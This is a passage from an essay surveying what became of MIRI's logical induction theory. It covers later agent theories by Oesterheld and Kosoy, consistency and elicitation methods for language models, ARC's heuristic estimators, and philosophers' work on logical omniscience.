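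This resolves the choice between $5 and $10. If the five gives a reward of 0.5 and the ten a reward of 1, one hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises 1. The agent receives the promised reward in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent must therefore estimate that its reward will be 1. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must take the ten in nearly every round. A hypothesis on which the ten is worthless can't prevent this, because the agent only has to test hypotheses that promise more than it expects. In Garrabrant's example, by contrast, a pessimistic trader could stop the agent from ever trying the ten.

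Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round, so that even one that has lost everything eventually gets another test.

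The allowance determines how soon these tests happen. The paper's example gives hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. All hypotheses together then receive less than 24 in the first million rounds, which also limits the agent's total overestimate. But if hypothesis number 10 recommends the ten and the highest rival bid is always 0.5, the hypothesis would need more than 10²¹ rounds to save enough to win. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the paper's conditions and would let it save enough within 1,000 rounds, but the limit on the overestimate would rise to about 3,300 in a million rounds, or 0.0033 per round. A designer can choose either allowance, but the criterion, like that of logical induction, doesn't limit how many rounds may pass before a test.

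The paper's five main theorems are:

- A BRIA exists for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, and needs only slightly more computing time than they do.
- A BRIA can't run within the same time limit as its hypotheses if it keeps facing real choices and estimating less than 1. Otherwise a hypothesis could work out the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise 1, and the agent would never test it.
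- If one option always guarantees a reward that a fast program can calculate, the agent does at least that well on average.
- If an option's rewards look random to anyone with limited computing power, the agent does at least as well as their average. It learns, for example, to prefer a bet on a distant binary digit of pi to a sure 0.4, but not to a sure 0.6.
- Two BRIAs that play a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives both more than they could guarantee alone, such as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

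The third theorem also covers a choice that a logically omniscient agent can't get right. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know that whichever option it chose, the other was better. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5. The theorem about games is less helpful, since it shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen.

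Oesterheld and colleagues also explain why they don't require agents to randomise. Random choices would let an agent minimise its regret, here the gap between its reward and that of the best option, but minimising regret can lower the reward itself. Suppose a predictor knows the agent's probability p of choosing option A, and makes A worth 0.25 + p/2 and B worth p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. One that always chooses B has no regret but gets only 0.25, a third as much.

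The theory keeps several features of logical induction, including competition among all programs within a time limit, wealth as a record of success, and guarantees that hold in the long run. It drops the probabilities for mathematical statements, so it also loses coherence and theorems such as self-trust. Without those probabilities, a BRIA can take the highest bid, while LIA has to search for prices that suit all its traders at once. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could bring coherence back, and whether the theory could help people build better real systems. The theory deals only with the reward in the current round, so it doesn't remove Garrabrant's second obstacle.

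### Kosoy's alternative

Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, used the market from logical induction without the logic. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, January 2017) argues that the principles of logical induction apply far more generally than to logical sentences. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (May 2017) applies them to predicting a sequence of observations.

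Kosoy started from Emmy's problem in *Embedded Agency*, which is that her hypotheses can't include a complete description of her world. Kosoy later said on the interview podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is too big to be one of them. But a complicated world may still have simple features. In a sequence of bits, for example, each bit in an odd position might repeat the one before it, while those in even positions follow no pattern the observer can find.

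An incomplete model describes such a feature and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The model for the repeated bits contains every distribution in which the repetition is certain. Kosoy proved that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true model on the list. The proof uses a market in which each model has gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecasts disagree with it.

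MIRI called this formalism "cleaner" than logical induction, and said it showed that the method was useful for ordinary prediction. The formalism works directly with probabilities for whole sequences, so it needs no separate construction for expected values. It also supports forecasts of the distant future, whereas the usual guarantees for prediction from expert advice cover only the near future. But Kosoy's analysis left out computing time, which had been central to the original problem.

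An agent needs a rule for choosing actions as well as forecasts. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, extended the idea to agents in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their agent considers the worst case its hypothesis allows for each action, and takes the action whose worst case is best. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the rule with bets on a colour. If the probability of red is between 30% and 60%, a ticket that pays $100 on red is worth $30 to this agent, and one that pays $100 on any other colour is worth $40.

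Appel and Kosoy use worst-case reasoning to handle predictors. They imagine one possible world for each prediction and give the agent an infinite reward if it proves the prediction wrong, so a world with a wrong prediction is never the worst case. If a perfect predictor pays $100 when it expects the agent to take the $5, the agent compares $105 for taking the $5 with $10 for taking the $10, and takes the $5 without having to experiment.

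They also require the agent to remember what it would have received if events had gone differently. Suppose it sees a fair coin toss and must then say "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it gets 1 for naming the side correctly and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The coin lands heads, and the agent knows it would have said "tails" on tails. If it considers only what can still happen, the worst case is 0 for either answer. If it also counts the tails branch, the worst-case average is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so it says "tails", as it would have planned to before the toss. Garrabrant's hidden coin requires the same kind of memory. Appel and Kosoy have not yet extended this to a full account of logical uncertainty, which they think will require a theory of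 how agents reason about their own thinking.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) added guarantees for a finite number of rounds. Their algorithm forms its beliefs with a prediction market, an idea they credit partly to Garrabrant and colleagues. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, which means no bettor can profit forever. Each model has a bettor that gains if the model is true and the odds differ from its predictions. Another bettor gains if the odds imply too much reward.

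With a finite list of models, one of them true, the total error of the market's predictions is at most

ln(2 × number of models / δ),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and each round's error is between 0 and 1. For 2²⁰ models and a δ of 1%, this is about 19, however many rounds there are. To choose actions, the algorithm weighs their expected reward against what they would reveal about which models are true, so it doesn't have to explore blindly.

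Logical induction lacks this kind of guarantee, but Appel and Kosoy obtained it for the easier problem in which answers arrive immediately. They acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

### How many people are still building

A small number of people are continuing the research that grew out of logical induction. Seven people have produced the main results on agents since 2017: Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Oesterheld, Conitzer, Kosoy and Appel. Most of them have worked at MIRI or with its support. The clearest sign of interest from outside MIRI is the theory by Conitzer and Oesterheld, who were both at Carnegie Mellon University when they published it.

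Kosoy's line of research is the most active. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) compared agents of this kind with conventional ones, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) addressed computing time. Brittany Gelb and David Dalrymple have written introductions to the research. But it draws on logical induction's market method, not its treatment of mathematical statements, so its growth is little evidence of whether agents will ever use logical inductors.

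Richard Ngo has mentored a researcher who wants to build on logical induction more directly. The researcher has two proposals, both still outlines. The first treats an action as a belief that comes true because the agent holds it. The second treats the order in which LIA lists its traders as a source of preferences, so an agent that keeps taking the five might simply prefer it. That would describe the agent's behaviour consistently, but it wouldn't help a designer who wanted the agent to take the ten.

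## Whether machine learning has used it or reached similar ideas alone

Nearly everyone who has built a theory of agents on logical induction has had some tie to MIRI. Machine learning is a far larger field, and since about 2022 its researchers have worked on problems that sound much like the one logical induction addressed, such as how to tell whether a model's probabilities contradict each other, or how to get true answers from a model when nobody can check them. Dewey had predicted that theory of MIRI's kind would not carry over to such systems. Citations alone can't show whether he was right, because a paper can list a result under related work without using it. How papers use the result is more informative.

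### What citing papers do with it

Besides the five works already mentioned, at least two others discuss logical induction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a research agenda that Andrew Critch wrote with David Krueger. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is about estimating mathematical quantities from informal arguments.

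| Work | Field | What it does with logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| *ARCHES* | AI safety | Describes the theory and asks for improvements |
| Rice and Manheim | AI safety | Mention it as an example |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Decision theory | Borrow the competition between programs for wealth |
| *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* | Logic and prediction markets | Borrows the polynomial-time traders and changes what they trade |
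| *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* | Mathematical estimation | Contrasts the theory with its own aim |
| Appel and Kosoy | Online learning | Borrow the use of a market to form beliefs |
| Levine | Mathematics for AI safety | Explains it in a paragraph |

Three of the seven borrow an idea, and four only discuss or mention the theory. None applies one of its theorems to a trained neural network. All seven deal with agents, prediction or alignment, where logical induction should be most useful, so a random sample would probably contain more passing mentions.

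*ARCHES*, which Critch co-wrote, contains the most useful criticism, although he also co-wrote *Logical Induction*. It credits logical inductors with avoiding a common mistake in earlier models of limited reasoners, which was to treat the output of a deterministic calculation as a random event. But the theory of logical induction sets no upper limit on what a limited reasoner can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. *ARCHES* argues that a working predictive theory of bounded rationality would let researchers skip experiments whose outcomes it already predicted. For example, such a theory might predict how well a model of a given size will guess the results of calculations it can't carry out, but the theorems about logical inductors don't mention size.

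*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh of the University of Warwick, argues that logical induction ignores the structure of general statements. Its rules treat "some number has property F" as a single unit and don't connect it to "41 has property F". In the market the paper proposes, a share in the first statement is an option. The holder may exchange it for a share in "at least one of these numbers has property F", for any finite list they choose. Someone who discovers that 41 has the property can swap the share for one in "41 has property F" and collect a dollar. A share in "every number has property F" works the other way round, with the opponent choosing the list.

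### Putting a price on contradictions

Later in 2024, Pallavi Sudhir was joint lead author of *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), the language model study that comes closest to a Dutch book. To evaluate a model's forecasts without waiting years for the outcome, the study measured how much money someone could make from contradictions between the forecasts.

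The calculation treats the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ gains

ln(p′/p) dollars if the statement is true, and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false.

A negative figure is a loss. The model's inconsistency on a group of related questions is the largest profit a trader can guarantee whatever the answers are.

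Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 50% and its negation 60%. The trader moves these prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.7 cents on the first price and gains 11.7 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 9.6 cents and loses 8.6. The profit is about one cent either way. In general, for probabilities p and q, it is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

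Probabilities of 89% and 1% also have a total ten points away from 100%, but they yield a profit of nearly six cents because the formula gives more weight to errors near certainty.

Paleka and colleagues applied this measure to ten rules of probability. One is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of both. They tested forecasters built from eight language models on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions written from news articles. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of related questions.

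The models often contradicted themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, gave up a guaranteed cent or more on 58% of the negation pairs from the forecasting sites, and on 56% of the pairs in which the second question only reworded the first.

All the questions had since been settled, so the researchers could then compare the models' inconsistency with their accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, so a positive correlation between inconsistency and Brier score means that more inconsistent models forecast worse.

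| Correlation of the Brier score with | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Profit on the negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Profit on all ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule predicts accuracy very well, but the ten rules together predict it only a little better than an ordinary exam does. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and that they tested only a small number of forecasters. A second measure of inconsistency, the number of standard deviations between a group of forecasts and consistent ones, gave higher correlations for the ten rules together, 0.85 and 0.66.

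They also wrote a program to repair the forecasts. It asks a model several related questions, finds the prices that a trader would move to, and reports those prices as the new forecasts. With GPT-4o mini, this made forecasts more consistent on the rule the program used, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Even on the rule it uses, the program can leave some inconsistency. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting each question against the next gives about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, which still disagree.

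Logical induction helps to explain why the repair did not carry over to other checks. A market that one trader can't exploit may still be exploitable by another, which is why the criterion covers every efficient trader. The trader in the language model study also has to make a profit in every possible case, as in the classic Dutch book, so it can't profit from forecasts that are wrong but consistent with each other. A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, but it would not be a logical inductor, because a logical inductor's traders see which statements turn out to be true and bet accordingly. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail, which would be a step towards testing against a whole class of traders.

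But their reference list doesn't include *Logical Induction*. They cite a 2002 paper by the economist Robin Hanson for market makers and an encyclopedia article for Dutch books. Pallavi Sudhir, who helped develop the profit measure and devised the repair program, had restated the logical induction algorithm ten months earlier, so that work may have shaped the project. The published method, though, needs only ideas that de Finetti and Hanson had already supplied.

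### Labels that support each other

Other researchers have used consistency to draw out what a model already knows. In 2022 Collin Burns and co-authors trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activity without telling it which statements were true. For each statement and its negation, the classifier produced two probabilities, p and q, and training made this quantity as small as possible:

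(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is the familiar requirement that the two probabilities add up to 100%. A classifier could satisfy it by answering 50% every time, so the second term rewards confidence.

As anyone who knows the Dutch book argument might expect, a classifier that calls every truth false and every falsehood true scores just as well under this method as an accurate one. So does a classifier that tracks some other property that a statement and its negation never share, such as whether a certain politician would agree with the statement. Critics pointed out in 2023 that many prominent features of a model's activity pass such tests.

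Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a further requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. It tries to maximise

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct, or ranking A above B and also B above A. The number α, which usually starts at 50, sets the weight given to predictability. Finding the best labels would take far too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It resolves any contradiction that a new label causes and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but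 less often as the search goes on.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or from the benchmark itself:

| Task | Labels from the new method | Supplied labels | Method of Burns and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
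| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

On the third task, the supplied labels came from ordinary human raters. On the last task, people scored only about 60%. Wen and colleagues also used their method to help train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet with no human labels. It did about as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. No application of logical induction has matched this practical result on a commercial model.

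The method resembles logical induction in combining logical and statistical patterns. Logical induction gets both from a single condition, whereas Wen and colleagues add the two and choose the weight by hand. This works well enough that they did not need a unified theory. When they removed the logical part, a penalty for contradictions, results on misconceptions became only moderately worse. But the penalty was essential for choosing between answers, because without it the program almost always gave every item the same label. Wen and colleagues think their success comes mainly from mutual predictability, and suspect that it also enforces subtler kinds of consistency that nobody could write down as rules.

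The theories differ more when the model's assumptions are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun and no outside answers corrected it. A logical inductor that saw the right answers would eventually learn the rule, because a simple trader could keep profiting by betting on the poem with the word "sun". The comparison is a little unfair, since Wen and colleagues set out to do without answers.

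Their references include neither *Logical Induction* nor any work on Dutch books. A separate paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), explains the method, but it uses "coherence" in a different sense, for the joint probability that a model gives to its own answers. It treats the search for coherent answers as a form of regularisation, which covers techniques that keep a model from fitting its data too closely, such as penalising large weights. Answers with a joint probability of 1/1,024 take ten bits to describe, and more coherent answers take fewer, so the method favours answers that are simple by the pretrained model's standards. The paper proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that produces the data, a condition that the poems about the sun do not meet.

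This is close to the kind of justification that Soares had hoped for in 2017, because a theory explains a method for getting better answers from a model that has no new evidence. But the theory uses description lengths and a prior, which are standard tools of Bayesian statistics, rather than traders.

Another recent method uses logical relations between answers without reference to betting. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) ask a model the same question several times and measure how far its answers conflict. Earlier methods group answers that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If half the answers are "1926" and half are "in the 1920s", these methods give an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, although the answers agree. Dong and colleagues count the vaguer answer towards the more specific one that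 implies it, so the entropy falls to 0. If the answers are divided equally between 1920, 1926 and 1929, no two can be true together, and the score doubles from ln 3, or 1.10, to 2.20.

The method had the best average rank of those tested across four sets of questions, and the best score in about half of the 96 comparisons. It relies on a separate neural network to predict which answers imply or contradict others. When that network predicted that A implies B and B implies C, in 97% of cases it also predicted that A implies C. A logical inductor gets such relations from proofs, which nobody has for ordinary questions about the world. Dong and colleagues cite neither logical induction nor Dutch book arguments.

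### Estimates from arguments

Direct influence is more likely at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano saw logical induction before MIRI published it and later criticised its reliability. In 2022 he returned to almost the same question, what to believe about a mathematical statement before there is a proof, and gave a different kind of answer.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, begin with twin primes, pairs of primes two apart. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If nobody knows of any connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities:

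1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln² N.

Between 10,000 and 10,100, this is about 1% for each x, so we should expect roughly one pair in that range. The same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes.

An argument of this kind can fail when someone notices a connection between the numbers. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For twin primes, the known connections have a smaller effect. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a number chosen at random. All the known corrections together raise the estimated number of twin primes by about 30%.

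The reasoning also works for programs too complicated to analyse exactly. SHA-256 is a standard program that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce a string of zeros? If each output is equally likely to be any string, and the outputs are independent, the probability is

1 − (1 − 1/2²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e,

or about 63%. No one could find this out by trying all the inputs.

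Mathematicians have long reasoned like this, and Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating the principle in nearly the same form in 2012. They wanted to make the principle exact. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and outputs "true", "false" or no verdict. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and any number of informal arguments, always output a best guess, and revise it when given another argument. It should be efficient and have six properties that they list. For example, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates for its terms.

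An estimator can easily violate the second of these properties. Suppose it always chooses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B be two complicated quantities, each either 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each of them ½, for a total of 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0, so the total must be 1. The presumption of independence gives each product ¼, for the correct total of 1. In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties.

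Logical uncertainty was in a somewhat similar position before 2016, with a list of attractive properties and nothing that satisfied them all. ARC nevertheless did not adopt logical induction as the answer. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations*, a follow-up from October 2024, acknowledges a resemblance between the two projects, but notes that logical inductors reason inductively, whereas its aim is a way to reason deductively from arguments. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes a similar contrast, treating the arguments as inputs to the estimate, and names Tao's essay as perhaps the closest earlier work.

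A logical inductor comes to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of 10% because traders who bet on 10% have done well on earlier digits. It doesn't need a reason why the digits should behave that way. Christiano and colleagues explicitly wanted a reason why the answer should be right, unless people have overlooked some structure, rather than an extrapolation from checking many twin primes. A mathematician with a good informal argument about a single statement would have to turn it into a trader's program, which might need years of successful bets before it affected the logical inductor's prices much.

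The two approaches also treat certainty differently. The argument about twin primes gives a probability of 100% that there are infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues accept this because their probabilities measure only the role of chance, not the possibility that someone will find a flaw in the argument. Even in the limit, a logical inductor doesn't become certain of a statement unless the axioms prove it. If they don't prove the twin prime conjecture, the inductor's limiting probability for it would be below 100%, which allows for an undiscovered surprise.

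The follow-up also requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its guess is too low on average, it should raise the guess now. Logical inductors obey a version of this rule only in the long run, and ARC hoped for an estimator that obeys it immediately. The shared requirement isn't evidence of borrowing, because it comes from the law of iterated expectations, a basic rule of ordinary probability theory that doesn't require a market.

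ARC's researchers therefore knew logical induction well and still chose another approach. It may have helped them see what they did not want, but they don't credit it with any part of their proposal, and the six properties and the presumption of independence have older sources.

### Proofs found by AI

AI systems settled many famous problems in mathematics in 2026, so mathematics is now an obvious place to look for a use of logical induction. Readers can't tell from the finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported whether Claude put a probability on any claim before proving it, because Lean only accepts or rejects steps. Claude would have used any such probabilities while searching for the proof.

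A search does need something like them. Suppose either of two lemmas would complete a proof. The first has a 30% chance of working out and takes 10 hours to try, while the second has a 60% chance and takes 40 hours. If the chances are independent, starting with the first takes an average of

10 + 0.7 × 40 = 38 hours,

and starting with the second takes 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 44. A system that had no sense of which claims were likely to be true would waste enormous amounts of time on a long proof. It could have such a sense without ever writing down a number, as a good mathematician does.

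The example also shows that success at finding proofs is an imperfect test of logical induction, because a prover has to decide what to work on and the theory doesn't cover that decision. Engineers have built systems that handle hard mathematics without first making a logical inductor, but this success doesn't show whether the systems' expectations about unproved statements are coherent or well calibrated.

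Researchers could test fairly easily whether a model behaves like a logical inductor. The checks that Paleka and colleagues designed for elections and news would also work on statements about large numbers, and a computer could settle as many of those as needed within minutes, without waiting until 2028. Researchers could ask a model for its probabilities, let it think for longer, ask again, and see whether the changes were predictable. They could also test whether it learns the frequency of a pattern before it can calculate the individual cases, the ability that most distinguishes a logical inductor.

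ARC's approach would benefit from a similar test. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing informal argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, partly because nobody had a way to tell a good argument of this kind from a spurious one. As AI systems settle more conjectures, researchers could write down what such arguments predict before the proofs arrive, then count how often the predictions are right.

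### A common ancestry

The similarities between logical induction and research on language models are better explained by shared earlier ideas than by one influencing the other. Ramsey and de Finetti had treated probabilities as prices by the 1930s, and Hanson had turned the idea into an automated market maker by 2002. Since the mid-2000s, statisticians have also had defensive forecasting, which chooses each probability so that a given betting strategy can't profit from it. That strategy has to vary continuously with the probability, for the same reason that LIA's traders do. LIA sets its price in essentially the same way when the market has one statement and one trader.

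*Logical Induction* extended these ideas in three main ways. It defended the market against all polynomial-time traders at once, counted possible gains as well as guaranteed ones, and showed that prices could become accurate long before the proofs arrived. The papers by Paleka, Wen and Dong and their colleagues use none of these. They share with the theory only ideas that were already available in 2015, so their success is little evidence about the part that was new. A defender of the theory might still take that success as a sign that MIRI was working on the right questions, since consistency between a model's answers has proved useful.

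## Whether circumstances limited its use

A useful result can go unused because few people read it, or because the people who know it best move on to other work. If either happened to logical induction, its limited use is only weak evidence against the theory.

### A long preprint and a short paper

Garrabrant and colleagues released *Logical Induction* as a preprint in September 2016. It is more than 120 pages long and came from a nonprofit outside academia. No journal appears to have published the full paper.

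A short version appeared in 2017 at TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge), a conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. In that version, Garrabrant and colleagues presented the theory as an answer to the philosophers' problem of logical omniscience and discussed Hacking, Garber and Eells. They called the theory "a partial solution" and conceded that how their algorithm updates its beliefs was "not very transparent". The short version leaves out the proofs and the construction of the algorithm, so readers still needed the preprint to check the main theorem.

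The lack of a journal version probably limited the paper's use more among philosophers than among machine learning researchers. Machine learning researchers build on preprints all the time, so it can't explain much of their indifference. Philosophers rely more on journals, and few would work through 120 pages on computability and trading strategies unless colleagues had recommended the paper.

### MIRI changes direction

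In slides for a seminar in autumn 2016, Critch said he hoped to improve the theory, for example by finding simpler conditions, and to use logical inductors to ask new questions about alignment. Existing ideas about incentives and competition assumed logically omniscient agents, and he thought researchers needed versions for agents with limited computing power. He also expected that people with other approaches to alignment would eventually encounter logical uncertainty, and so converge with MIRI to some extent.

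MIRI's priorities soon changed. It began a new line of research in 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly out of concern that some might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Public work on agent foundations continued. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. That verdict was not about logical induction, which came earlier. But in January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research in general, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of research and called for governments to halt work on more powerful AI. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

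The institute with the most reason to develop and explain logical induction therefore made it a priority for only a short time. Secrecy also leaves the evidence incomplete, since MIRI's researchers may have used the theory in unpublished work. That would count as uptake, although MIRI's own verdict on its private research suggests that it would not have been successful.

MIRI's loss of interest may have been a judgement on the theory. In 2017, the year MIRI began its new line of research, Garrabrant described two major obstacles to building agents on logical inductors. If MIRI had found an obvious next step, it might have taken it. Its change of direction is therefore partly a circumstance that limited the theory's use and partly a sign that the people who knew the theory best did not know how to continue.

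The five authors also went separate ways:

| Author | Main work after 2016 | Further work on logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Agent foundations at MIRI until 2024 | The two obstacles, and a brief treatment in *Embedded Agency* |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Research at MIRI, then human genetics | No major extension |
| Andrew Critch | AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and a start-up | Criticism and suggestions in *ARCHES* |
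| Nate Soares | Running MIRI, then public advocacy against building superintelligence | No major extension |
| Jessica Taylor | Independent writing and research after leaving MIRI in 2017 | No major extension |

Garrabrant stayed closest to the original subject, but even he turned to questions other than how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, starts from an agent that can freely choose among a set of actions. It gives a mathematical account of how those choices look at different levels of description and of what several agents can do together.

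### Philosophy as a test

The philosophers' problem is older than MIRI and has nothing to do with neural networks. If logical induction has had little influence in machine learning only because it doesn't describe the systems engineers build, philosophers should have been more interested.

On the whole, philosophers have not taken up logical induction either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a standard survey of the field, lists the papers by Hacking and Garber but not *Logical Induction*. Its closing section describes four areas into which Bayesian ideas have recently spread, and reasoning with limited computing power is not one of them. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) studies the kind of reasoning that Corfield thought logical induction neglected, but it sets logical omniscience aside as one of several "yet unresolved issues" for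 Bayesians.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, addressed the problem directly. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on Hacking's proposal of 1967. A Dutch book has to win in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. Pettigrew counts every world that the person has not yet ruled out, whether by observation, by reasoning or in some other way. Consider a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is checking the formula

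((p → q) → p) → p.

This is a law of logic, but it is not obvious. The student may reasonably start out unsure of it and grow more confident with each of the four rows they complete.

Pettigrew's worlds resemble the plausible worlds of logical induction, which also become fewer as theorems arrive. But Pettigrew requires a person's probabilities at every moment to be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds that person has not ruled out, and a logical inductor can violate this requirement on any given day. LIA, for example, gives a price of 0 to both a sentence and its negation if its firm trades neither.

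In the long run, however, logical induction requires more than Pettigrew does. His requirement doesn't specify how to choose the weights, so somebody who has calculated nothing could be 99% sure that a distant digit of pi is a 7, as long as they split the remaining 1% among the other nine values. They could do the same for the next digit and the one after that. Logical induction rules out this habit if it continues forever. Garrabrant and colleagues had already complained that Hacking gave no guidance on what to believe before a proof, and the same complaint applies to Pettigrew's extension of Hacking's view.

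Pettigrew does better on the question of when a person ought to think harder, which logical induction leaves open. His answer uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information. Suppose someone will win $10 if they correctly say whether a certain number is prime, and they consider both answers equally likely. A guess is worth $5 on average. A calculation that settles the question raises this to $10, so they should do the calculation if the effort costs them less than $5. In general, a person is open to criticism for not reasoning if the expected benefit outweighs the effort.

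This explains why it seems irrational to doubt a simple logical truth but not a difficult one. It also explains what is right about the old ideal. A being that could reason instantly and without effort ought to know every logical truth, but it would not have to know every fact, because gathering evidence about the world might still take effort.

Pettigrew does not cite *Logical Induction*. He began the paper after an invitation to a workshop on bounded rationality at Harvard in October 2019, presented it to the American Philosophical Association, and thanked ten philosophers and the journal's referees for their help. If philosophers had been discussing the theory by then, somebody would probably have brought it up, so the omission is fairly good evidence that it had not reached the people working on the same problem.

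### A philosopher who had worked with Garrabrant

Josiah Lopez-Wild is a more puzzling case, because he had written *Cartesian Frames* with Garrabrant. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), he proposes a theory of rational belief for any agent that a computer program could imitate. He ignores limits on time and memory to keep the theory general, and argues that nobody can be obliged to hold beliefs that no program could calculate.

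His main result concerns a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number is equally likely to win. De Finetti thought a rational person could believe in such a lottery. Each number must have probability 0, and so must every finite set of numbers, while the set of all of them has probability 1. Lopez-Wild shows that no program can calculate these probabilities. Suppose a program reads the description of a set piece by piece and has so far learned only that the set contains the numbers from 1 to a million. The set may stop there, which would make its probability 0, or it may include every number, which would make it 1. The program faces the same problem however long it waits, so any estimate it gives might be badly wrong. Lopez-Wild concludes that believing in such a lottery cannot be a norm for agents like us.

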